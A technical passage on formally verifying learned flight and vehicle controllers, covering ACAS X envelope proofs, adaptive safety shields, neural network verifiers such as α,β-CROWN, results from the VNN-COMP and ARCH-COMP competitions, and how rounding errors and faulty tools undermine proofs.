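ACAS Xu's counterpart for airliners advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Its designers specified how aircraft might move and how bad each outcome would be, and an optimisation program used this to compute a table of scores. The table isn't a neural network, but it raises the same difficulty because no engineer wrote its entries and there are hundreds of billions of situations to check. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved an envelope separately from the table, then compared the two. The FAA sponsored this work as part of the system's development.

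The property rules out near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Jeannin and colleagues assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the equipped aircraft changes only its vertical speed. The pilot responds to most advisories within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity.

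Each advisory has a least vigorous response that still complies with it. For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", for example, this response is a gentle upward curve followed by a straight climb. Every other compliant flight path lies on or above it. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder stays below this path and outside the collision zone around it.

Suppose, for example, that the pilot reacts at once from level flight, and that an intruder at the same altitude approaches head-on at 800 feet per second. The aircraft reaches the required climb rate of 25 feet per second after about 3 seconds, and after t seconds it has climbed at least 25t − 39 feet. It must be more than 100 feet above the intruder by the time they are 500 feet apart, and climbing that far takes about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore provably safe if the aircraft start more than about 4,950 feet apart.

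Jeannin and colleagues wrote the condition in two ways. One refers to every future moment, which suits the proof. The other is a few inequalities on the present state, which a computer can check quickly. They proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that the two are equivalent.

They then tested the table at 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a 3-second pilot delay, 2.3 per cent of the points (about 15 billion) were counterexamples, where the table's advisory failed the condition although another advisory would have passed. The other 97.7 per cent include points where no advisory could be proved safe.

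In one counterexample the aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet above it, which was descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, the two aircraft would have passed through the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally. The table's advisory was "do not climb", so the aircraft would have levelled off in the intruder's path, with a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The developers traced the problem mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of the time until the two aircraft met, and they began to improve that estimate. In other counterexamples the table gave no advisory when an immediate one would have prevented the near-collision.

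However, many counterexamples were harmless, because the condition required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it for ever, whereas the real system can strengthen or reverse its advice every second. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore proved a weaker condition, which also accepts an advisory if a later one can still correct it. Depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration, the weaker condition left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, at most 0.14 per cent of the grid. At a further 11 to 14 billion points, no available advisory met the proved condition. The comparison took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each.

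The proof covers the conditions, but the comparison with the table is a test, although a very large one. The system interpolates between grid points in flight, and Jeannin and colleagues show that this can produce an advisory that is not the best one at any neighbouring grid point. The comparison also assumes perfect sensors and omits the system's in-flight adjustments for nearby ground or for coordination with other aircraft.

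### Who writes the property

A person chooses the property to prove, and neither a proof assistant nor a game solver can check whether it is the right one. In the braking example, the proof is correct, but the engineer wrote a rule only for the obstacle ahead and forgot about obstacles behind. Once the vehicle is moving away from the obstacle ahead, every command that keeps it moving away is authorised, so it may reverse at any speed into whatever is behind it.

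The ACAS X model similarly omits the ground. It contains only two aircraft, so a descend advisory can satisfy the proved condition at an altitude where following it would be fatal. The designers knew this and handled the ground elsewhere in the system, but anyone who reuses the envelope also needs to check that their own system does the same.

The 500-foot and 100-foot limits are also a choice, since aircraft outside them may still be uncomfortably close. Jeannin and colleagues wrote the limits as symbols throughout, so their theorem holds for any size of collision zone. A regulator who wants a larger zone doesn't need a new proof, although the comparison with the table has to be rerun.

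### Conservatism and scale

A proved envelope must exclude every unsafe command, but it may also exclude some safe ones. Jeannin and colleagues state that their conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. In one of their examples, an intruder is above the aircraft at exactly the 500-foot boundary, and the two are flying apart. The condition rejects a climb advisory, although only an infinitely fast climb could cause a near-collision. Rejecting the advisory in such a case does little harm. But if an envelope wrongly rejected many ordinary commands, the fallback would keep interrupting a competent controller.

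The computation needed to solve a game grows with the number of states, which multiplies with every added quantity, as it does in a table of cases. The water tank has essentially one continuous quantity, its level, and already needs 602 states. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the shield needs to model only what matters for safety, which may be a small part of what the learned controller deals with. This works well for a tank but helps less for an aircraft, where position, speed and attitude all affect whether it can avoid a collision. Feng and colleagues add that dividing continuous motion into cells often reduces precision and sometimes safety.

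Proofs in dL need no cells. The train's condition is one formula for all positions, speeds and braking rates, and it would be no longer for a heavier train. The main drawback is the human effort required. The ACAS X proofs involved arithmetic with 18 variables, and the standard algorithm for eliminating "for all" and "there exists" from such formulas could not produce the checkable version in a reasonable time, so Jeannin and colleagues derived it by hand from the geometry. Smaller problems take less effort. Feng and colleagues report that 27 of their 32 proof tasks needed little or no human help, and that an experienced user could finish each of the others in under an hour.

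Hobbs and colleagues describe a compromise for plants that are too complicated for either method. The engineer proves in advance that a small set of states is safe, such as a loiter circle for an aircraft. In flight, a program simulates the fallback from the present state to check that it reaches this set without breaking a rule. This avoids computing the whole safe set, but the simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

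### When the plant departs from the model

Suppose the vehicle in the braking example, at x₁ = −8 and x₂ = 3, receives the authorised command u = 0.14. A second later it is 4.93 metres from the obstacle and moving at 3.14 metres per second, and full braking would just stop it in time. If the brakes deliver only 80 per cent of the modelled force, it needs 6.16 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, even though the monitor worked correctly and every command was authorised.

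Another weakness of Alshiekh and colleagues' shield is that it permits every action once an observation contradicts the model. The shield is only guaranteed to work in environments that fit the model, so after a contradiction the game counts as won for the controller. This makes sense mathematically, but in a vehicle the first contradiction should trigger an alarm or a fallback.

The usual reply is the one that Hobbs and colleagues suggest for the damaged spacecraft, a robust set. If the engineer assumes that the brakes deliver between 80 and 100 per cent of the commanded force, some command must keep the vehicle in the set for every force in this range. For an approaching vehicle, the set becomes

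−1.6x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0.

The state x₁ = −8, x₂ = 3 is still in the set, but the envelope now runs only from −1 to about −0.19, so the controller has to brake where it could previously have coasted or sped up a little.

The water-tank model is already robust in this way, because it gives ranges for the flows and the game uses the worst value at every step. For ACAS X, the assumption that most needed relaxing was that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, replace it with a game in which the intruder chooses its own manoeuvres and may, perhaps out of confusion, make a collision more likely. They prove conditions under which the equipped aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision.

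The set computed for brakes at 80 per cent guarantees nothing if they fall to 70 per cent. Allowing for 50 per cent would be safer, but the vehicle would then need 9 metres to stop from a speed of 3, so x₁ = −8 would no longer count as safe at that speed. Whoever chooses the range must balance protection against usefulness before the vehicle moves.

### Shields that learn their bounds in operation

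Feng and colleagues prove the envelope with the uncertain quantities left as symbols, rather than fixing their range in advance. The shield fills in the bounds from measurements while the system runs. It starts with wide bounds and permits more actions as they tighten. The proof must show that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, so new information cannot leave the system without a safe action.

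The main example is a train on a track of unknown slope. Gravity adds an acceleration f(x) that depends on the position x. The engineer knows an upper limit F on f(x) and a limit k on how fast it changes along the track. If the brakes alone slow the train at a rate B, a fixed shield has to assume a deceleration of only B − F everywhere. If B is 1 and F is 0.5, the shield must allow 9 metres for a train moving at 3 metres per second to stop. If the shield can establish that the slope ahead adds at most 0.1, it needs to allow only 5 metres.

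The measurements contain random errors, so a bound from measurements holds only with some probability. Suppose that the train measured a value ω at position y, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. Then, except with probability ε,

f(x) ≤ ω + k|x − y| + zσ.

The term k|x − y| allows for the slope changing between y and x, and z depends on ε (z is about 5.2 for ε = 10⁻⁷). Averaging 25 independent measurements divides the error term by 5, but some will come from further back along the track, which increases the distance term. The best choice of measurements depends on the track and the sensor, and Feng and colleagues let the learning agent choose.

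The agent could make the statistical bounds invalid by picking whichever measurements look most favourable. The shield hides the measured values until the agent has decided which ones to combine, and doesn't let it reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. Each new bound uses up part of a fixed safety budget, the total probability of error that the designer accepts. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps working with the existing bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the whole run is safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget, provided that the real system fits the model and its assumptions about measurement errors.

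They tested the idea in four simulated tasks. One train repeatedly crossed the same hill, and another had to handle new tracks. A robot had to find a bridge in the dark, and an aircraft had to avoid an intruder that might or might not be following ACAS X advice. The table gives average scores from three runs, with the second train tested in two conditions. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Score, no shield | Score, fixed shield | Score, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
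|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 |
| Train, irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 |
| Train, smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft and intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 |

No crashes occurred with either kind of shield, during training or afterwards. Without a shield, the trained aircraft crashed 25 times on average in 10,000 test steps. With the fixed shield, the robot could not learn the task because that shield never uses information about where the bridge is. The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance lost with the fixed shield, and almost all of it for the aircraft. Once its measurements showed that an intruder was following ACAS X advice, the aircraft could manoeuvre more gently.

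The scores are better evidence than the absence of crashes. The simulators were built to satisfy the shields' assumptions, so the theorem already implied there would be almost no crashes, and three runs are far too few to check a budget of 10⁻³ for a whole training run. On a real railway, someone would have to justify the limit k on how fast the slope changes and the assumed distribution of sensor errors. Averaging doesn't remove errors that persist from one reading to the next, such as those from a miscalibrated sensor, so the shield may become more permissive when it should not.

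## Exhaustive analysis of the trained network

Engineers can check a learned controller against an envelope before flight as well as during it, because a program can analyse a trained network over a whole region of inputs at once.

Verification tools take problems in a standard form. The engineer describes a set of inputs and a set of bad outputs, usually with linear inequalities, and the tool searches for an input in the first set that produces an output in the second. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. The tool may also run out of time before reaching either result.

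### Bounding the output over a region

The two-neuron network for the spacecraft is small enough to analyse by hand:

u = 1 − ReLU(s + 1) + ReLU(s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂.

Position x₁ and velocity x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, so s lies between −2 and 2. Suppose an engineer has to prove that the network never commands an acceleration above 1.1. The true maximum is 1, so the property holds, but a tool has to prove this from the weights.

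Interval bound propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The first neuron's input, s + 1, lies between −1 and 3, so its output lies between 0 and 3. The second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. These ranges allow u to be as large as 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, a bound too loose to prove the property. The bound is loose because the intervals do not record that both neurons receive the same s. For u to reach 2, s would have to be at most −1 in the first neuron and 2 in the second.

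Linear bound propagation keeps this information by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line for the second neuron is (s + 2)/4. The first neuron enters u with a minus sign, so its lower line applies, and

u ≤ 1 − α(s + 1) + (s + 2)/4.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can still reach 2, but with α = 0.25 the terms in s cancel and leave u ≤ 1.25. In a deeper network, the tool substitutes such lines layer by layer until the bound depends only on the inputs. α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool of recent years, uses gradient ascent to find good slopes for all the neurons together.

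### Splitting the region

A bound of 1.25 still does not prove that u stays below 1.1, so the tool splits the problem into cases. One natural place is s = −1, where the first neuron switches on. If s ≤ −1, both neurons are off and u is exactly 1. If s ≥ −1, the first neuron's output is exactly s + 1. The second neuron's input now lies between −2 and 1, which gives it a tighter upper line, (s + 1)/3. The bound becomes

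u ≤ −s + (s + 1)/3 = (1 − 2s)/3,

and this is at most 1. Both cases stay below 1.1, which proves the property. Interval bounds would still allow u = 2 in the second case, so a tool that used only intervals would have to split again.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The tool discards every case whose bound proves the property and splits the others further. It also runs the network on promising inputs to look for a real counterexample. When the network has few inputs, tools often cut the input region into smaller boxes. In larger ReLU networks, they split on neurons, as in the example. Once a case fixes every neuron as on or off, a linear program can determine exactly whether the property holds there. Given enough time, branch and bound can therefore always determine whether a ReLU network satisfies the property, but it is practical only if the bounds eliminate most on-off patterns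 early.

Exact set propagation computes the actual set of outputs rather than a bound on it. A tool such as nnenum carries a set of inputs through the network and splits it in two wherever a neuron is on for some of the inputs and off for others. For the spacecraft, this gives three pieces: u = 1 when s is below −1, u = −s in the middle, and u = −1 when s is above 1. If a piece reaches the bad outputs, the tool can return the whole region of inputs that leads to them, which is more useful than a single counterexample.

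### What the tools can solve

Researchers have compared these tools since 2020 in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout scored zero. The organisers scaled the points so the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

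α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, about 95 per cent. The rates differ greatly between benchmarks, as this selection shows.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
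| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% | 56.0% | 43.0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% | 33.5% | 41.5% |
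| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | not entered | 77.8% |

The ACAS Xu instances test ten properties on 45 networks of 300 neurons each. When researchers first analysed these instances, some took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its instances allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller, but their attention layers contain nonlinear operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks also exclude instances that a basic method could prove, so the rates would probably be higher on randomly chosen photographs.

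*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again. A newcomer, vibecheck, came second. Its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT came third and fourth. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It finished ninth, though the four tools below it all entered fewer benchmarks.

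### Local and global queries

Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness. For one photograph, the tool must prove that the network's classification stays the same when every pixel changes by up to a small amount. For the vision transformers, this amount is 1/255 of the brightness range in each of 3,072 inputs. The box of images within these limits covers about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of all possible images. Most images outside the box are meaningless noise, but the next frame from a moving camera will usually be outside it too. An engineer would learn little from two hundred such proofs about what the network does during a flight.

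The safety-certificate benchmark uses global queries, which cover every state in which the controller may have to act. Its designers combined a controller, the equations of motion and a learned certificate into one network. The verification tool has to show, across a whole bounded state space, that the certificate's safe region obeys the safety rule and that the system never leaves that region. This is the one-step check of an invariant, written as a query about a network. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances.

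Another benchmark requires the same kind of evidence about a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor moving in a plane. α,β-CROWN, the only entrant, proved 68 of the 80 instances and refuted the other 12. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small trained network that approximates them, so that the tools can handle the problem. Applying the proofs to the quadrotor would still require a bound on the error of that approximation.

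Global queries are feasible only for much smaller networks than local queries are. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* reports that local robustness proofs sometimes reach networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, while its own largest global analysis involved 270 ReLUs. Many flight controllers, however, have few inputs and don't need large networks.

### From an envelope to safety for unlimited time

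How useful a global query is depends on the property it tests. The same paper's method, VerSAILLE, derives the property from a proved envelope, so a one-step result about the network implies safety for unlimited time.

ModelPlex derives a monitor formula from a control envelope proved in differential dynamic logic. VerSAILLE uses this formula before flight in a query for a state inside the proof's invariant where the network's command makes the formula false.

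In the braking example, with one command per second, and as long as the vehicle is still approaching the obstacle at the end of the second, the query asks for a state with

−2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0 and −2(x₁ + x₂ + u/2) − (x₂ + u)² < 0,

where u is the network's output for that state. In such a state the vehicle could still stop in time, but after one second of the network's command it no longer could.

If a sound tool proves that every command the network issues from inside the invariant is authorised, the envelope's induction proof covers the network for unlimited time. The paper makes this argument rigorous by representing the trained network as a program in the logic with exactly the same behaviour, and proving that the envelope's safety theorem carries over to this program. The tool never has to simulate the vehicle, so no approximation errors build up over time. If engineers retrain the network,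 they keep the envelope proof and repeat only the tool's query.

The theorem can also restrict the state to the ranges on which the engineers trained the network. This restriction is often necessary because a network may do anything outside its training data, but the guarantee then applies only while the state stays within those ranges.

### Queries with curved boundaries

The braking query contains squares such as x₂², but standard network verifiers accept only linear inequalities combined in restricted logical forms. The paper's second method, Mosaic, makes it possible to use these verifiers on such queries.

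Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight lines. For speeds x₂ between 2 and 4, for example, x₂² lies between the lines 6x₂ − 9 and 6x₂ − 8. The lines divide the input space into flat-sided regions, which Mosaic arranges so that they don't overlap. For each region, it collects all the combinations of outputs that would break the property and passes them together to an ordinary network verifier, which analyses each region only once. For one of the collision-avoidance networks, writing out every combination of conditions could produce up to 39 trillion cases, while Mosaic generated about 19,000 queries.

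The straight lines are approximations, so some of the reported counterexamples may be false. Mosaic therefore has the verifier return whole regions of counterexamples, each small enough that the network is a single affine formula inside it. A separate solver for polynomial inequalities substitutes that formula into the original curved conditions and checks whether a real violation remains. The size of this check depends on the number of inputs and outputs, not the number of neurons. The check removes the false alarms, so the combined method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

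The method was first applied to a cruise controller that follows another car. In a network with four layers of 64 neurons, about 3 per cent of the inputs led to unsafe commands, and some of these ended in a simulated crash. The network was retrained twice, with some of the training runs starting inside the counterexample regions. In about two minutes, the method then proved the new network safe everywhere except at very small distances and low relative speeds, where an emergency brake could take over.

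### The vertical collision-avoidance networks

The largest case study concerns networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, similar to those Katz and colleagues studied. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and chooses among nine advisories. The system uses a separate network for each previous advisory. The paper takes its envelope and invariant from Jeannin and colleagues' work on ACAS X and considers intruders in level flight. The analysis covers relative altitudes up to 8,000 feet either way, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the two aircraft come close horizontally.

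| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | proved safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | proved safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
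| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network changed it to a descent at the same rate, and six seconds later the aircraft were within the near-collision limits. Earlier studies had proved these networks correct in some special cases and incorrect in others. This analysis covers every state in the chosen ranges and took about 28 hours in total on a laptop processor.

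The number of regions doesn't measure how dangerous a network is. A single patch of bad states can contain thousands of affine pieces, and encounters may rarely pass through it. An advisory outside the envelope also doesn't always lead to a collision, since an envelope can reject safe commands.

The two proofs exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, so they don't show that the networks give an alert whenever one is necessary. They also apply only to level intruders. When the researchers searched part of the space with climbing and descending intruders, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check on curved conditions because the straight-line approximation alone had left false alarms.

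The researchers also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts made it fail. They report finding the problem only through verification. Random tests would have found it only by producing the right gust in the right state, whereas the proof covers the worst gust in every state. How much this matters for a real airship depends on how often such gusts occur, which the analysis doesn't address.

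### Rounding errors

All these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum is rounded to 100,000,000. If the computer does the subtraction first, the result is 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors may add them in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

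In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors can invalidate a proof. They took networks that a complete verifier had certified as robust around particular images and used these errors to find inputs that broke the certified property. Rounding was still a problem in 2025, when the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They published two sets of results. The official set accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when they replayed it, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

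The choice made a large difference on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. Under the strict rule, a tool called NNV reported 190 proofs and won. With the tolerance, the organisers counted 19 of these proofs as wrong, and NNV's score fell to zero. NNV's statistical method for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of the errors.

Ladner and colleagues point out that allowing a tolerance relaxes the conditions and so changes the problem. One tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output misses the violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers no longer treat the counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof. This is reasonable for a competition, but for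 an aircraft what matters is what happens on the flight computer, and the organisers acknowledge that their fixed reference machine cannot settle borderline cases for other hardware.

A verifier can allow for rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and by including the rounding errors the network itself may make. The bounds become slightly looser but hold for the actual arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for its calculations on ordinary processors. The claim doesn't cover graphics processors, which the fastest tools rely on and which were available to PyRAT in the 2026 competition.

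Engineers can also leave a margin. If rounding can change the spacecraft's command by at most 0.001, a proof that the ideal command never exceeds 1.099 is enough for a limit of 1.1. A network that picks the advisory with the best score needs more care, because a tiny error can change the choice when two scores are nearly equal. If both advisories are in the envelope at that point, the change does no harm. Otherwise engineers have to treat every near-tie as if the network might output either advisory.

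### Faulty verifiers

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors, and false proofs are hard to notice. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but when a tool reports that none exists, the competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer, so the claim stands unless another tool finds one.

Some benchmarks have known answers for this reason. One encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, half of them with solutions. Another, SoundnessBench, consists entirely of instances with counterexamples that its designers hid from standard search methods. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found all 50 in 2025, while NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA, a tool from Munich, 18. Both tools earned points for these false proofs under the official strict rule, but received penalties when the tolerance was applied. The α,β-CROWN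 team designed SoundnessBench, but the other tools' answers are still wrong. Both NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 logic puzzles correctly, so passing one such benchmark is weak evidence that a tool has no errors.

One tool in the same results, SobolBox, uses sampling instead of proof. It runs the network on well-spread inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, SobolBox reported that 816 properties held. The organisers counted 403 of these verdicts as wrong with the tolerance and 21 under the strict rule.

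A more thorough remedy is to make the verifier produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. For the two-neuron network, the certificate would consist of the split at s = −1 and the two bounds, u = 1 on one side and u ≤ (1 − 2s)/3 on the other. The checker uses exact fractions to confirm that the two cases cover the whole range and that each bound follows from the weights. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split, so an error in the search can't produce a false proof that passes. For a large network, the certificate may contain very many cases, which take time to store and check.

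Kaulen and colleagues call such certificates a long-term goal for the competition, but the 2026 rules still gave full points for an unsupported claim that a property holds. Certificates would be especially valuable for a tool like vibecheck, whose code was largely written by a language model. They would also help with VerSAILLE, where the final theorem depends on the correctness of a proof assistant, a network verifier and two other solvers. A certificate based on exact arithmetic would still describe the ideal network, so the engineer would have to account separately for rounding on the flight computer.

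## Model checking the controller and the vehicle together

VerSAILLE doesn't need to compute the vehicle's motion over time, but it does need an envelope that someone has already proved safe. Without one, engineers can use closed-loop reachability analysis, which computes the states the vehicle can reach under the controller. The engineer chooses a set of starting states, and a network verifier bounds the commands the controller can issue anywhere in that set. Another program uses the equations of motion to compute the states the vehicle could reach after one control period, allowing every command within those bounds. These states become the starting set for the next period. If no forbidden state appears in any of these sets or among the states the vehicle could pass through during each period, every run from the original starting set is safe for the time the computation covers.

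### How the bounds grow

Take the spacecraft again, with u = −x₁ − x₂, a thrust limit of ±1, and position and velocity both restricted to between −1 and 1. Suppose the controller issues a command every half second and holds it. After each period,

x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.125u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + 0.5u.

If the position starts between 0.4 and 0.5 and the velocity between 0 and 0.1, the command lies between −0.6 and −0.4. A program that stores only these ranges calculates the lowest next position as 0.4 + 0 − 0.075 = 0.325. The true minimum is 0.35, but the program combines the smallest position and velocity with a command of −0.6, which the controller issues only when both are at their largest. The next period then starts from a range that is too wide, so the error compounds.

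| Time (s) | True width, position | Computed width, position | True width, velocity | Computed width, velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 1.0 | 0.109 | 0.322 | 0.075 | 0.388 |
| 1.5 | 0.072 | 0.604 | 0.086 | 0.742 |
| 2.0 | 0.035 | 1.144 | 0.079 | 1.415 |

At 2.5 seconds, the computed positions extend to −1.15, outside the permitted range, so the proof fails, although the true positions then lie between −0.09 and −0.06.

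Splitting the starting box in half in both directions halves the width of every later box. But the boxes nearly double in width at each step, so this gains only about one more step for four times the work.

A better remedy is to keep the formula that links the command to the state. Substituting u = −x₁ − x₂ before taking ranges gives the true widths in the table. A network has no single formula like this, so tools enclose its output between simpler functions of the state and carry those forward. The gap between the enclosing functions still adds a little error in each period, as do approximations of nonlinear equations of motion. Because these errors accumulate, guarantees usually cover only seconds of operation.

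### The ARCH-COMP competitions

Researchers compare closed-loop tools each year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition attached to a workshop on verifying systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, cover CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover the same tools except NNV. The 12 benchmarks and the hardware were the same in both years, and the organisers don't rank the tools.

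The properties cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds. The table gives the 2026 results and computing times for the five aerospace properties. "Unknown" means that the tool neither proved the property nor found a violation.

| Benchmark | State variables | Duration | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | refuted, 7 s | refuted, 6 s | refuted, 2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | unknown |
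| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | proved, 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 7 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | no result listed | unknown |
| Collision avoidance (8 cases) | 4 | 10 s | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 2 proved, 2 refuted, 4 not listed |

These three tools reached the same verdicts in 2025. In its last appearance, NNV also refuted the airplane property and agreed on all eight collision-avoidance cases, but its bounds were too loose for the quadrotor, attitude and docking benchmarks.

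The quadrotor must climb to about 1 metre and stay within 6 centimetres of that height, starting with position and velocity errors of up to 0.4 in every direction. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts. CORA represents sets with polynomials that preserve more of the link between state and command, and it finished about a hundred times faster. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting errors of up to 0.004.

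In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one and must keep its speed below a limit that becomes stricter as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

Nobody has solved this spacecraft problem, although its equations of motion are linear and it has only four state variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set also leaves almost no room for error. At its nearest corner, 99 metres away, the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted start is 0.396. Overestimating the thrust on the 12-kilogram spacecraft by 0.1 newtons for one second adds 0.008 metres per second to the computed speed, which is more than the whole margin. JuliaReach proved the property when the starting velocities were half as large.

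Frequent commands also make verification harder. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds. Only CORA verified this benchmark, and only after shrinking the starting set to 40 per cent of its size in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6 per cent of its volume.

How a network was trained can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. One benchmark has two controllers of the same size for a robot that must avoid an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained conventionally, on individual states, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states.

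Progress on these problems has levelled off. The *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* lists three tools and ten benchmarks, and two of the tools proved more than in the year before. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* lists five tools and 12 benchmarks, with speed-ups of up to ten times. In 2025 the returning tools proved just one more instance, and in 2026 the verdicts were essentially unchanged. The main improvement in 2026 was speed. After a rewrite of its libraries, JuliaReach cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. Most instances already had an answer, so the flat count is weak evidence about the tools' limits. But the networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and more realistic plants.

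### What a proof assumes and what a failed run means

A closed-loop proof applies only to the plant described by its equations, and so does a refutation. In the benchmark airplane model, mass, moments of inertia and gravity are all set to 1, and the controller commands forces directly, with no aerodynamics. The refutation therefore applies only to this simplified airplane.

The model also includes the timing of the controller's commands. Most of the tools model the controller as issuing a command and holding it until the next one, as a flight computer does, while immrax models the command as changing continuously. For a pendulum controller that acts every 0.05 seconds, the other tools proved that the pendulum reaches its permitted range in time, but immrax found a starting state from which it doesn't. Both results can be right because they concern different systems. The same difference may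 explain why the tables list a violation for immrax on the attitude-control benchmark, although the accompanying text describes the property as verified.

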